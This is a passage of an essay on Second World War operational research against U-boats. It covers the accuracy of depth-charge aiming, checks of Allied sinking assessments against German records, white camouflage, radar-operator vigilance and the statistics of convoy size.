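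Coastal Command told crews to aim at the conning tower. In a later British analysis of 43 photographed attacks from March to October 1943, crews no longer allowed too much lead, but their sticks landed on average 86 feet too far along the aircraft's track. The ORS could tell that the new error came from the aircraft because the direction of the error changed with the direction of approach. Crews attacking from ahead of the beam dropped their sticks about 12 yards astern of the aiming point, while those attacking from behind it dropped them about 18 yards ahead.

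The overshoot was worse in Liberators and Catalinas, whose pilots lost sight of the boat below them before release. With practice, American pilots in training cut their overshoot from about 135 feet to 18 in three weeks, during which each made about 100 attacks. In Coastal Command, bomb aimers who had dropped more than ten practice bombs in the previous month made bad attacks 15 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those who had dropped fewer, though some of this difference may be because keener or better crews practised more.

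After putting the errors measured from the photographs into its calculations, the ORS also recommended increasing the spacing of the charges from 36 feet to 100, which it expected to raise sinkings from 19 per cent of attacks to 26. Coastal Command accepted the recommendation in March 1943. The American method helps to explain why a wider stick does better despite the gaps it leaves. The table gives the chance of a sinking with four charges and the aiming errors that the American analysts assumed, ignoring any scatter of the individual charges.

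| Aim and spacing | Attack along the boat's length | Attack across the boat |
|---|---|---|
| 60 yards too far ahead, 36 feet apart | 19% | 6% |
| Centred on the boat, 36 feet apart | 27% | 22% |
| Centred on the boat, 100 feet apart | 39% | 20% |

In an attack along the boat, each charge is lethal over 190 feet of the aircraft's track. Charges 36 feet apart mostly cover the same water, and a wider spacing covers more water without leaving gaps. In an attack across the boat, the wider spacing leaves gaps, but the longer stick also hits some boats that a shorter one would miss because of bad aim, so the loss is small. The American analysts preferred about 75 feet for all angles and found that somewhat different spacings did nearly as well.

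Correcting the lead matters even more in this calculation. Lancaster University's *Aiming Errors* reports an estimate that this correction increased sinkings by 50 per cent, which seems plausible and perhaps low. Neither change needed a new weapon. It is hard to say how much each contributed in practice, because crews adopted them at about the time U-boats began staying on the surface to fight.

The Mark III bombsight, which reached the squadrons in large numbers in mid-1943, then reduced the average range error from 180 feet to 130 and the average line error from 56 to 33. The sight measured only range, so the improvement in line puzzled the American analysts. Lancaster University's explanation is that the bomb aimer now chose the moment of release, which left the pilot free to concentrate on flying straight. Sinkings rose by about 35 per cent, but that figure rests on only 32 attacks, 16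 of them photographed.

### Checking the verdicts against German records

After the German surrender, the Allies could compare the grades they had given attacks with a list of lost U-boats. *Agreement Between Allied Assessments of Attacks on U-Boats and the Results Revealed*, an appendix to the American study, gives the comparison.

| Period | A | B | A and B together | German list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
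| September 1939–June 1940 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| July 1940–March 1941 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 13 |
| April–December 1941 | 26 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| January–September 1942 | 27 | 23 | 50 | 50 |
| October 1942–June 1943 | 79 | 49 | 128 | 144 |
| July 1943–May 1944 | 117 | 79 | 196 | 206 |
| June 1944–May 1945 | 105 | 54 | 159 | 179 |
| Whole war | 391 | 213 | 604 | 643 |

The committee's overall count of sinkings was only 6 per cent too low. The German list also includes boats lost to mines and accidents, for which the committee had no attack to grade. British assessors in the First World War had counted too many sinkings, and their successors deliberately asked for stronger evidence.

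Totals can be accurate even when individual verdicts are wrong, though. From July 1940 to March 1941 the assessors awarded seven B grades, and nobody has confirmed any of them as a sinking. In other periods, sinkings that the assessors had graded lower roughly offset the mistaken Bs.

The evidence also varied with the enemy. There were 79 A and B grades for Italian submarines, against 80 actual losses, and 91 per cent were As. For Japanese submarines there were 100, against 123 actual losses, and only 38 per cent were As. Italian crews tended to surface and surrender, whereas Japanese crews seldom surfaced, and Allied ships in the Pacific had less time to search for wreckage.

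Later research changed many individual credits. McKee (1991), in *Some Revisionist History in the Battle of the Atlantic*, reports sixty changes, affecting about 9 per cent of the submarines sunk in the Atlantic battle. The air forces under Coastal Command lost twelve credits and gained nine. For example, an RAF squadron lost its credit for U-132 because the boat had sunk two days before the squadron's attack, destroyed by the explosion of an ammunition ship it had torpedoed.

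Several reversals show that assessors could reach the wrong verdict even when a crew had not exaggerated. In April 1944 a Canadian Sunderland dropped its charges across a surfaced U-boat, and assessors credited it with sinking U-311, which had gone missing. The attack was as good as it had looked, but the boat was U-672, which got home badly damaged and reported it. Two Canadian frigates had probably sunk U-311 two days earlier. In September 1942 the captain of the corvette HMCS *Morden* was convinced that he had at least badly damaged a U-boat, but the committee found the evidence insufficient. Credit for sinking the missing U-756 went first to an RAF aircraft and later to an American one, but now belongs to *Morden*.

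Sometimes the attackers and the assessors were both wrong. The US Navy's *Recommendation for Reassessment of Attacks* (1945) includes a case from May 1942 in which a Coast Guard cutter depth-charged a sonar contact and then tracked it for 13 hours as it lay motionless on the bottom. The assessors graded the attack B, but German records showed no U-boat in the area.

German records did not always lead to the right answer either. The same memorandum recommends raising two attacks near Gibraltar from G to B because U-869 had disappeared and these attacks seemed the most promising explanation. The evidence was some lumps of oily sludge, which nobody had sampled. In 1991 divers found a wreck off New Jersey and later identified it as U-869.

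McCartney checked the Admiralty's final list, dated 1946, against wrecks in the English Channel from the last eleven months of the war. Of the 28 U-boats listed for that area, 20 were where the list placed them. Three other entries had the wrong boat at the right place, and ten wrecks did not correspond to any entry. Counting each loss once, the list was right in 20 of 35 cases, or 57 per cent. It was right in 81 per cent of cases up to the autumn of 1944, while decrypted signals let the Admiralty follow most of the boats, and in 36 per cent after the U-boats largely stopped using their radios. Twelve of the 15 wrong entries were graded B, compared with three of the 20 right ones. Some of the wrecks' identities remain tentative, so these percentages could change.

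### When a biased count still ranks two tactics correctly

An analyst comparing two tactics can tolerate a good deal of error in the grades, provided the same error affects both. Let *p* be the true share of attacks that sink the boat, *s* the share of real sinkings that assessors credit, and *f* the share of failures that they wrongly credit. The credited success rate is then

$$c=ps+(1-p)f$$

If *s* and *f* are the same for both tactics, the credited rates differ by

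$$c_X-c_Y=(p_X-p_Y)(s-f)$$

If tactic X sinks 20 boats in 100 attacks and tactic Y sinks 10, X will still be credited with more sinkings on average, as long as assessors are more likely to credit a real sinking than a failed attack. Assessment errors shrink the gap, however, so the analyst needs more attacks to see it.

| How assessors judge | Credited to X | Credited to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both tactics: 80% of sinkings and 5% of failures credited | 20 | 12.5 |
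| The same, but only 30% of X's sinkings credited | 10 | 12.5 |
| The same as the first row, but 15% of Y's failures credited | 20 | 21.5 |

Comparing two stick spacings is fairly safe if similar aircraft use them against similar targets. Comparing attacks on surfaced and submerged boats is riskier, because a boat that sinks in full view leaves better evidence. In the second half of 1942 American aircraft earned an A or B in 24 per cent of attacks on fully surfaced boats and 3 per cent of those on boats that had been down for less than 15 seconds. Assessors would have had to credit real sinkings eight times as often in the first group to produce that gap by themselves, which is hard to believe, but they may well have widened it. (The percentages represent about four sinkings and one.)

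A known bias can strengthen a comparison if it favours the side that does worse. The American analysts compared British depth charges, which exploded close to the intended depth, with American ones, which tended to explode too deep. Because the American sample included submerged boats, they counted both sinkings and serious damage for the American charges but only sinkings for the British, and calculated that this more than made up for the difference. The British charges still had a higher success rate at every stick size, from 20 per cent against 11 for the smallest to 55 per cent against 36 for the largest.

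Post-war records badly distorted comparisons between mines and other weapons by crediting ships and aircraft with U-boats that mines had sunk. No crew was there to report when a U-boat hit a mine, and assessors tended to match unexplained losses to attacks they knew about. The 1946 list attributes one of its 28 U-boats in the Channel to a mine. McCartney now attributes six of the 33 wrecks to mines and none to aircraft acting alone.

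## Sighting records, aircraft colour and lookouts

An aircraft crew had to see a U-boat to attack it, preferably before anyone on the U-boat saw the aircraft. Sightings were more common than sinkings, and a crew could report that a boat was diving without having to judge whether it later sank. One of the ORS's first jobs was to go through all the sightings up to May 1941 and note how far the boat had submerged when the crew first saw it.

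In nearly 40 per cent of cases the boat was already diving, and in another 20 per cent only its periscope was showing. The Air Ministry concludes that at least 60 per cent of the boats had seen the aircraft first. "At least" is a little strong, because a boat at periscope depth might have dived for some other reason, but some of the boats still on the surface had probably seen the aircraft and not yet started to dive.

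### Boats that nobody saw

The ORS was also certain that many U-boats had dived without any aircrew seeing them. The sightings support this. A crash dive took roughly half a minute, so if crews often arrived during one, other boats must have started diving a little earlier and disappeared in time.

Blackett had already estimated how many. Smithsonian magazine's *Paint it White* quotes the account in Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*. In April 1941 Blackett visited the operations room in Liverpool, where a wall map showed the estimated positions of all U-boats in the Atlantic. He knew how many hours Coastal Command was flying and where. On the back of an envelope he worked out how many U-boats the aircraft should have sighted, and the answer was four times the number they were reporting. (Later analysts built this kind of sum into a theory of search, in which "sweep width" measures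 how wide a strip a searcher effectively clears.)

Either the U-boats were cruising submerged or most of them were seeing the aircraft and diving in time. Prisoners said that U-boats seldom submerged unless they had sighted an aircraft, so Blackett preferred the second explanation. He estimated that about four in five escaped this way, although a fourfold shortfall in sightings would mean three in four.

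Combined with the sighting records, his estimate implies that of every 100 boats aircraft should have sighted, they sighted 25, and only ten of those were still fully on the surface. The other 15 were already diving or showing only a periscope. The 75 unsighted boats had not necessarily all dived. Aircrew may have overlooked some of them, and the positions on the map were estimates.

The ORS also noted that nearly 30 per cent of the U-boats still visible when attacked had been found in visibility of less than two miles, a much larger share than the frequency of such weather would explain. U-boat crews were evidently relying on sight to detect aircraft. Some also failed to dive in good visibility, so their lookouts were far from perfect.

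A rough calculation shows why poor visibility helped aircraft so much. If a boat needs 30 seconds to disappear and the aircraft flies at 150 knots, the aircraft must get within 1¼ nautical miles unnoticed to arrive while the boat is still visible. In two-mile visibility, the lookouts have only about 18 seconds to notice the aircraft and start the dive. If they can see it at ten miles, they have three and a half minutes.

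The ORS concluded from this that aircrew could learn to spot U-boats from further away in clear weather, but that this would mainly bring more sightings and only slightly more attacks. A crew that sees a boat at eight miles instead of five gains little if the boat's lookouts have already seen the aircraft at ten. To get many more attacks, the Command had to make its aircraft harder to see.

### A dark aircraft against a bright sky

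Many of Coastal Command's aircraft were night bombers diverted from Bomber Command, which had painted them black to reflect as little light from searchlights as possible. In Budiansky's account, the idea of changing the colour came up when an RAF wing commander asked Blackett what colour the aircraft were.

Other people had raised the matter of aircraft colour earlier. Hansard (1940), the record of parliamentary debates, records that the MP Geoffrey Mander asked in April 1940 whether the Command's aircraft would get a camouflage better suited to flying over water, like that of the navy's aircraft. The minister replied that the flying boats already had a similar scheme, but that landplanes also needed concealment on their airfields. In the spring of 1941 No. 15 Group, one of the Command's formations, asked permission to paint the undersides of its Wellingtons and Whitleys light blue instead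 of matt black. The ORS encouraged these experiments, and its own contribution was to explain why a pale colour should work and to estimate how much it would help.

A U-boat's lookouts saw an aircraft against the sky. West of Britain the sky was usually overcast, with no direct sunlight. Light from the sea lit the underside of the aircraft, and it was only about one-twentieth as strong as the light from the sky. Even a surface that reflected all of it would therefore look dark. The contrast between aircraft and sky is

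$$C=\frac{B_{\text{sky}}-B_{\text{aircraft}}}{B_{\text{sky}}}$$

where *B* is brightness. For an underside that reflects a share *ρ* of the light falling on it, this comes to

$$C=1-\frac{\rho}{20}$$

On these figures, repainting the underside hardly changes the contrast. Repainting the sides has more effect, because half of a vertical surface's view is sky, so it receives about ten times as much light as the underside. In the table, black paint is assumed to reflect 5 per cent of the light and white paint 80 per cent.

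| Surface | Paint | Brightness compared with the sky | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underside | Black | 0.3% | nearly 100% |
| Underside | White | 4% | 96% |
| Side | Black | 3% | 97% |
| Side | White | 42% | 58% |

When an aircraft is a distant speck, the eye responds roughly to its contrast multiplied by its apparent area. That area shrinks with the square of the distance, so in clear air the greatest distance at which a lookout can see the aircraft is proportional to the square root of its contrast. By this rule, white paint cuts that distance by about 2 per cent for a surface facing straight down and by 23 per cent for one facing sideways.

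The sides and nose of the aircraft probably mattered more than the underside, which the Air Ministry's account stresses. An aircraft at 5,000 feet and three nautical miles away is only about 15 degrees above the horizon, so the lookout sees it mostly from the front or side. The Command painted both the undersides and the sides white.

No paint could make the underside as bright as an overcast sky, so the ORS considered fitting lamps there. According to Lancaster University, the ORS dropped the idea because aircraft could not supply enough power. The lamps would have had to provide about 96 per cent of the sky's brightness over the whole underside.

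Lancaster University dates the first experiments with white undersides on aircraft to September 1941. By the end of the year the Command had a colour scheme for three aircraft roles, and it kept the scheme's main features for the rest of the war.

| Role | Underside | Sides |
|---|---|---|
| Operations where crews might meet searchlights | Black | Black |
| Normal operations at sea | White | White |
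| The Mediterranean and other regions of strong sunlight | White | Dark sea grey |

### How much the white paint gained

Tests showed that a white aircraft could get about 20 per cent closer than a black one before anybody saw it. Williams used this measurement to predict that white aircraft would sight, and sink, 30 per cent more U-boats.

The two figures fit together reasonably well. Go back to the aircraft that must come within 1¼ miles unseen. If white paint shortens every sighting distance by a fifth, it will also catch the boats whose lookouts would have noticed a black aircraft at anything up to 1.56 miles:

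$$\frac{1.25}{0.8}=1.56$$

If the distances at which lookouts noticed aircraft were spread evenly over this range, 25 per cent more boats would be caught on the surface. The increase would be larger if lookouts seldom let an aircraft get very close, which seems likely. An increase of 30 per cent is therefore believable if the 20 per cent figure is right.

Lancaster University reports another result, in which white aircraft sighted 40 per cent more U-boats before they submerged than black aircraft did. It warns against relying on either test figure, because the test conditions were very poor. The 40 per cent gain would have been especially hard to confirm against real U-boats. To be reasonably sure that it was not luck, the ORS would have needed about 60 sightings of boats not yet diving by black aircraft and 84 by white aircraft in the same number of flying hours. At one sighting every 350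 hours, with four boats in ten not yet diving, that would have taken about 105,000 hours of flying. In late 1941 the Command was making only about 18 attacks a month.

Later accounts also give different figures for the paint's effect. Walton writes that it improved the detection of unsubmerged boats by 20 per cent, which appears to be the measured distance restated as a rate of sightings. Lancaster University's *OR against the U-boat* gives an estimate that white paint doubled sightings. The sighting rate did double, but this can't be attributed to white paint. According to Smithsonian magazine, crews flew about 700 hours for each sighting during the winter and 350 hours by the summer of 1941, after "the camouflage change and other improvements". If the white experiments began only in September, the doubling came before them. Some of No. 15 Group's aircraft may have been light blue by the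 summer, which could have helped a little.

Summer also brought longer days and better weather, and the number of U-boats was growing quickly. If twice as many boats are in the patrolled area, crews should make twice as many sightings per hour even if they change nothing. A better measure is the share of sighted boats that had not yet begun to dive, since this does not depend directly on how many boats there were or how long the aircraft flew.

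Even that share depends on how good the German lookouts were. Walton notes that the ORS thought worse training of U-boat crews might have contributed to the improvement. Germany's fleet of ocean-going U-boats nearly quadrupled between April and December 1941, so many of the men on watch must have been new to the job. Sending white and black aircraft on the same patrols in the same weeks would have separated the two effects, because both would have met the same crews, but a clear answer would have required a great deal of flying.

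The case for white paint rests mainly on the optics and the distance test, not on the sightings that followed. That evidence was probably enough, because paint was cheap and black had no advantage over the open sea by day.

### Training the lookouts

Better lookouts could find more of the boats that had failed to notice the aircraft, though they could not solve the problem alone. One member of the ORS devoted himself to improving them. He toured the stations, teaching crews what to look for and how to scan the sea in a regular pattern, and urged captains to drill their crews and rotate their duties. Crews found their binoculars tiring to hold up for long periods, so he invented a support that took the weight off their arms. The section also pressed headquarters for better lookout positions, clear-vision panels and windscreen wipers.

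The instruction to crews that k9kiwi transcribed, which seems to date from about mid-1943, made much of this compulsory. At least two men had to keep watch at all times, covering the half-circle ahead from wingtip to wingtip. One of them always had to have binoculars, and captains were to change the lookouts every half hour if possible. The lookouts were to search far enough out to have a good chance of seeing a U-boat before its crew saw the aircraft.

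Crews also had orders on how to avoid being seen. In clear weather they were to patrol at 5,000 feet. If cloud below that height covered no more than half the sky, they were to fly above it, preferably 500 to 1,000 feet clear of the tops. If there was more cloud, they were to fly close to its base to use it as cover. In low haze they were to fly much lower, because a U-boat's lookouts could see upwards through the haze better than along the surface.

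Aircraft with radar still needed lookouts. German receivers could pick up the older ASV Mark II, so crews were normally supposed to leave it off by day unless visibility fell below three miles or they were flying above thick cloud. It is unknown how many extra U-boats crews found because of the lookout training, since it came in alongside the new paint and better equipment, and no squadron went without it for comparison.

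### How long a radar operator could watch

Radar operators had much the same job as the lookouts, watching a screen for a small spot of light, called a blip, that might not appear for hours. The ORS found that aircraft with large crews picked up more targets than those with small ones. Large crews could relieve the operator more often, but they also tended to fly in different types of aircraft, so the difference was only weak evidence that tiredness mattered.

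Early in 1944, according to the Air Ministry, the ORS looked for the effect directly. It took contacts from operational flights and noted how long the operator had been on watch when each one appeared, treating contacts with aircraft and with U-boats separately. A simple count would have been misleading, because fewer watches lasted long enough to produce a late contact. The ORS therefore compared the contacts with the number of watches still running:

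$$\text{efficiency at minute } t \;\propto\; \frac{\text{contacts at minute } t}{\text{watches still running at minute } t}$$

Suppose that 1,000 operators begin a watch and all of them are still watching after 20 minutes, but only 400 after 70. They make 50 contacts between the tenth and twentieth minutes and ten between the sixtieth and seventieth. Contacts have fallen by 80 per cent, but contacts per 100 operators still watching have fallen by only half, from 5 to 2.5.

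The ORS found that efficiency rose to a peak after about a quarter of an hour, then fell rapidly and stayed low after about 40 minutes. At the time, the average watch lasted well over an hour.

The method had two weaknesses. Nobody knew how many blips the operators had missed, so the ORS had to assume that targets were equally likely to appear early and late in a watch. Also, the longest watches were probably more common in small or badly organised crews. If those crews performed worse throughout their watches, efficiency would seem to fall with time even if no operator was getting tired.

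A laboratory could remove both problems. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review, dates the start of this work to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why airborne radar operators were missing submarines. The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, as *Workload Transition* points out, so poor training or lack of effort was unlikely to explain the misses. Mackworth worked in Cambridge under Kenneth Craik, whose group became the Medical Research Council's Unit for Research in Applied Psychology early in 1944. *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*, a later history from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, records that Craik soon saw a use for the studies in setting working hours in industry.

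Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face. A pointer moved round it in small, equal steps, and the subject had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* says the test lasted two hours. The experimenter knew when every double jump occurred, so he could count the misses and compare the same people early and late in the watch. They began to miss more jumps after about half an hour.

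He also tried ways of preventing the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove it, as could telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. For Coastal Command, this meant that relieving radar operators was likely to help, but lecturing them on the importance of their work was unlikely to help much.

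Conditions in the clock test were very different from those in a noisy aircraft over the Bay of Biscay, so the test could not show by itself that real operators behaved in the same way. The ORS studied real operators but could not control who kept the long watches or what appeared on their screens. Neither the artificial task nor the mix of crews can explain the decline in both settings, but a loss of attention can. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two studies of the same kind would have been, even if the match in timing was partly luck.

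Psychologists still disagree about what declines. An operator might become worse at telling a blip from the clutter on the screen, or might see it as well as before but demand more certainty before reporting it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to such tests in the early 1960s, separates the two. It measures the ability to tell them apart as

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{signal}}-\mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma}$$

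*d′* is the difference between the average impressions that a signal and noise make on the observer, divided by their spread. The criterion is a separate quantity, which describes how certain the observer must be before reporting a signal. Klein and Feltmate describe two studies from 1963, one of which attributed missed signals to a stricter criterion and the other to a fall in *d′*. They add that people may stop looking at the screen for a while, which can resemble both at once. Coastal Command did not have to decide which explanation was right, because a fresh operator was a sensible remedy in each case.

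Both the ORS and the Cambridge scientists concluded that a watch should never last more than half an hour. The Command accepted their evidence but had operators change every 45 minutes. The Air Ministry dates this rule to after the ORS study of early 1944, but the instruction from about mid-1943 already set a 45-minute limit, to be kept "when possible". The limit may have come from Craik and Mackworth, who had sent the Command preliminary advice on radar watches in 1943, and the ORS study may later have strengthened the case for enforcing it.

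If an operator worked at full efficiency for 40 minutes and at half efficiency after that, cutting a 70-minute watch to 45 minutes would raise average efficiency by 20 per cent, and cutting it to 30 minutes would raise it by 27 per cent. The instruction also gave each operator at least an hour on other duties between watches, so manning the screen continuously took three trained men. Under the same rule, three men could have kept half-hour watches, with exactly an hour between them.

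## Convoy loss statistics, convoy size and air cover

Blackett's group at the Admiralty was measuring how much escorts and aircraft protected convoys. More of either would help, but both took time to build. After the heavy losses of autumn 1942, the group looked for changes the navy could make quickly and began to study how convoys were organised. The history site Weapons and Warfare quotes Blackett's account of the work at length.

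The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It considered about 40 merchant ships the best size and did not allow more than 60. It also had a rough rule for the number of escorts, which nobody could trace to its source. For a convoy of *N* merchant ships,

$$\text{escorts}=3+\frac{N}{10}$$

Blackett noticed that the rule for assigning escorts contradicted the belief that large convoys were more dangerous. Under the rule, three convoys of 20 ships would have five escorts each, or 15 in all, but a single convoy of the same 60 ships would have only nine.

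The group then examined the losses of the previous two years, dividing the convoys by size at 40 ships. The last column of the table below is the average convoy size multiplied by the loss rate.

| Convoys | Average size | Share of ships lost | Ships lost per convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 40 ships | 32 | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| Larger than 40 ships | 54 | 1.1% | 0.6 |

Ships in large convoys had been more than twice as safe as ships in small ones. Blackett did not do the original analysis. Lloyd, in a 2021 thesis on U-boat tactics, identifies it as a paper of 27 January 1943 by L. Solomon and a colleague, based on 88 attacks on convoys.

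### Finding the convoy and getting inside

Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, so the group spent several weeks looking for an explanation, with help from what captured U-boat men had said. A merchant ship was lost only if a U-boat found its convoy, got through the screen of escorts and then sank that ship in particular. If a U-boat that gets inside sinks *k* of the *N* ships, the chance of losing any one of them is

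$$P(\text{lost})=P(\text{found})\times P(\text{gets through})\times\frac{k}{N}$$

The group concluded that U-boats were almost as likely to find a small convoy as a large one. A U-boat that got inside the escort screen sank the same number of ships in either, because even a small convoy offered more targets than it could attack. Its chance of getting through depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. With the same number of escorts per mile, a convoy of 60 should therefore lose as many ships as a convoy of 30, and each ship should be half as likely to be sunk.

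American analysts were less sure that a convoy's size made no difference to its chance of being found. In *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of their wartime study, they point out that U-boats often spotted smoke, and that in a large convoy some ship was nearly always smoking. In their example, the average sighting distance was 6 miles for a single ship, 11 for a convoy of eight and 23 for a convoy of 64. They took the distance to grow roughly as the cube root of the number of ships. On that rule, merging two equal convoys cuts the expected number of sightings by 37 per cent rather than by half.

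Wolf packs could cancel much of this gain. If U-boats find half as many convoys but twice as many boats gather around each one, the number of attacks stays the same. The American analysts calculated that ships in convoy should be lost at about a tenth of the rate of ships sailing alone. In American waters in early 1942 the actual ratio was a fifth, with monthly losses of 4 per cent in convoy and 20 per cent alone. The analysts suggested that each U-boat that found a convoy had, on average, brought in one more.

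The claim about sinkings inside the convoy has firmer support. A torpedo fired from the side at ships 140 yards long and 800 yards apart has a chance of 140/800 of hitting one as it crosses a column. One with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards away, crosses about three columns before it stops, so its chance of hitting something is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{140}{800}\right)^{3}=0.44$$

Additional columns make no difference because the torpedo never reaches them. In 41 pack attacks on convoys of 15 or more ships in 1941 and 1942, each attacking U-boat sank between 0.7 and 1.2 ships on average, with no clear trend by convoy size. In smaller convoys, losses rose with size. American submarines sank 0.36 ships per Japanese convoy of two, 0.71 per convoy of five and 1.07 per convoy of ten.

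### Escorts per mile

If every ship takes up the same amount of sea, a convoy's area grows in proportion to the number of ships, but its perimeter grows only as the square root. With *E* escorts, the number per mile of perimeter is therefore proportional to *E*/√*N*. When *m* equal convoys merge and keep all their escorts, it becomes

$$\frac{mE}{\sqrt{mN}}=\sqrt{m}\,\frac{E}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Merging two convoys raises the number of escorts per mile by 41 per cent, and merging four doubles it.

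The real gain is probably larger, because the escorts sail some distance outside the merchant ships. If a convoy covers 6,000 yards by 4,000 and its escorts are 4,000 yards out, they have to defend a line about 45,000 yards long. Doubling the convoy's area lengthens that line by 18 per cent, to about 53,000 yards, so doubling the number of escorts as well gives 69 per cent more escorts per mile.

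The Admiralty's old rule already kept escorts per mile of perimeter almost constant, within about 6 per cent for convoys of 20 to 60 ships by the square-root formula. Blackett's argument therefore implies that ships in a convoy of 60 were about three times as safe as those in a convoy of 20, even without any extra escorts from merging convoys.

Convoys with more escorts tended to lose fewer ships. In North Atlantic pack attacks, each U-boat present sank on average 0.88 ships when the convoy had one to four escorts, 0.75 when it had five to nine and 0.34 when it had ten to 15. The American analysts thought these figures understated the benefit of escorts, since the navy tended to send more of them where it expected more danger. But a straight line through the figures implies that 16 escorts would stop all sinkings, which even the analysts found hard to believe.

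### Speed, route and luck

Ships were not assigned to large and small convoys at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as speed. Between August 1942 and January 1943, fast eastbound convoys averaged 40 ships and lost 1.3 per cent of them, while slow ones averaged 41 and lost 4.6 per cent. That gap is larger than the one Blackett found between large and small convoys, and size cannot explain it. If the large convoys in his comparison were more often fast ones, some of their apparent safety came from speed.

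Fast westbound convoys lost 3.2 per cent and slow ones 3.7 per cent. The American analysts traced the routes and found that westbound convoys had mostly sailed 200 to 400 miles further south than eastbound ones, with less air cover from Iceland. They suspected that a few extra knots helped most when aircraft were forcing the U-boats to dive.

To compare convoy sizes more fairly, they used 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the same part of the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943.

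| Merchant ships in convoy | Days with a sinking, per convoy | Ships sunk per convoy | Escorts per convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 30–49 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 50–69 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

This supports Blackett's conclusion quite well but doesn't fit part of his explanation. The largest convoys had about three times as many ships as the smallest and hardly any more escorts, so by the square-root rule they had about 40 per cent fewer escorts per mile of perimeter. U-boats should therefore have got through more often, yet they sank about the same number of ships per convoy. Escort density may have mattered less than the group thought, or the result may be due to chance, because the comparison includes only about 50 days with a sinking.

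The table leaves out stragglers, ships that had fallen behind their convoy. U-boats sank 160 ships in all, but the averages account for only about 110, so stragglers were a large part of the losses. If ships straggled more often from large convoys, those convoys would look safer than they were. The analysts thought the effect was small, since ships usually straggled because of engine failure.

Counting ships also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because losses came in clumps, with an average pack attack sinking nearly six ships. At Blackett's rates, 100 small convoys would have suffered about 14 such attacks and 100 large ones about ten. If large convoys lost the same percentage of their ships as small ones, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about one time in 35. This is good evidence that large convoys lost a smaller percentage, but it is much weaker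 than a loss rate cut by more than half might suggest. The American figures add to it, although the two sets of records probably overlap.

McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War* says that another analyst worked out the perimeter argument only after Blackett had made his recommendation, but Blackett's own account puts the explanation first. The order matters a little because it is easier to explain a known pattern than to predict one. N. Falconer's *On the Size of Convoys* (1976) used the study as an example of how leading wartime scientists worked.

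### The new orders

Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic. After what he called "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in spring 1943, and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing.

Convoy losses then fell dramatically, as McCue writes, but it is hard to credit much of the fall to convoy size. The U-boats withdrew in May, within weeks of the new orders, and the Allies had made several other gains that spring. The large convoys never faced a long campaign like that of the previous winter, so the earlier records are still the best evidence for them.

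Large convoys also delayed cargo, because ships waited longer for them to assemble and ports became more crowded. In an American example, ships spend ten days at sea and 15 in port when they sail in convoys of 30, but 20 in port when they sail in convoys of 90. Each voyage, including the time in port, then takes 30 days instead of 25, so a ship carries a sixth less cargo in a given time. At Blackett's two loss rates, and with no new ships being built, a fleet in large convoys would save lives from the start, but it would take about nine months for its smaller losses to bring its monthly cargo level with that of a fleet in small convoys.

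### The records of 1918

D. W. Waters, a naval officer who became an Admiralty historian, thought the scientists had taken far too long to recognize the value of large convoys. Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, essays first published in 1995 and 1996, argues that English and Dutch commanders had known it since the seventeenth century. He also found supporting figures from 1918, when Atlantic convoys averaged 15 ships and Mediterranean convoys 7.5, and the Mediterranean loss rate was exactly double. The records were in the basement of the building where Blackett's group worked, and Waters believed the group could have used them to establish the rule within hours, early in 1942.

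The mathematics was not entirely new either. Another part of the series, The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, describes an analysis of convoy defence by a Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life. The Admiralty printed the analysis early in 1918 but ignored it.

Waters is right that somebody should have looked, but his own experience suggests it would have taken longer than a few hours. He had the 1918 figures for several years and could not explain them, because he assumed that ships in convoy were equally safe everywhere. He thought of checking convoy size only when a physicist, W. E. Dawson, happened to mention the rule.

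Waters also claimed more than his figures support. The two groups sailed in different seas, and a difference in the U-boats or escorts there could have doubled the loss rate. The convoys were small, in the range where sinkings per convoy still tended to rise with size. American submarines sank about 10 per cent of the ships both in Japanese convoys of seven or eight and in those of 13 to 20. Only 19 convoys were in the 13-to-20 range, so this does not refute Waters, but it shows that the rule was not certain to hold at those sizes. U-boats attacked convoys singly in 1918, so someone would still have had to check whether the rule held against wolf packs.

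### Torpedoes from outside the screen

Blackett's argument assumes that each U-boat gets inside the escort screen and picks its own targets. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, ask what would have happened if a whole pack had stayed outside and fired together at the middle of the convoy. The Germans had a torpedo with enough range for this tactic, which the Royal Navy called "browning". In September 1940, the Navy's anti-submarine staff calculated that 70 to 95 per cent of torpedoes fired from about 8,000 yards would hit a ship in a 45-ship convoy.

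Convoy SC 107 lost 15 of its 42 ships in November 1942 to a pack of 14 U-boats, or 1.07 ships per U-boat. In a computer simulation of the convoy, 16 U-boats on the two flanks fired 64 torpedoes within about a minute and sank 29 ships, or 1.81 per U-boat.

Lloyd and colleagues argue that browning reverses the advantage of large convoys. A convoy with four times as many ships is twice as deep, so a torpedo crossing it is about twice as likely to hit a ship. They conclude that each ship would be twice as vulnerable. That does not follow if the number of torpedoes stays the same, because twice as many hits are spread over four times as many ships. The table compares one large convoy with four small ones that have the same total number of ships and escorts. This assumes that each convoy is equally likely to be found and that doubling the escorts per mile halves a U-boat's chance of getting through.

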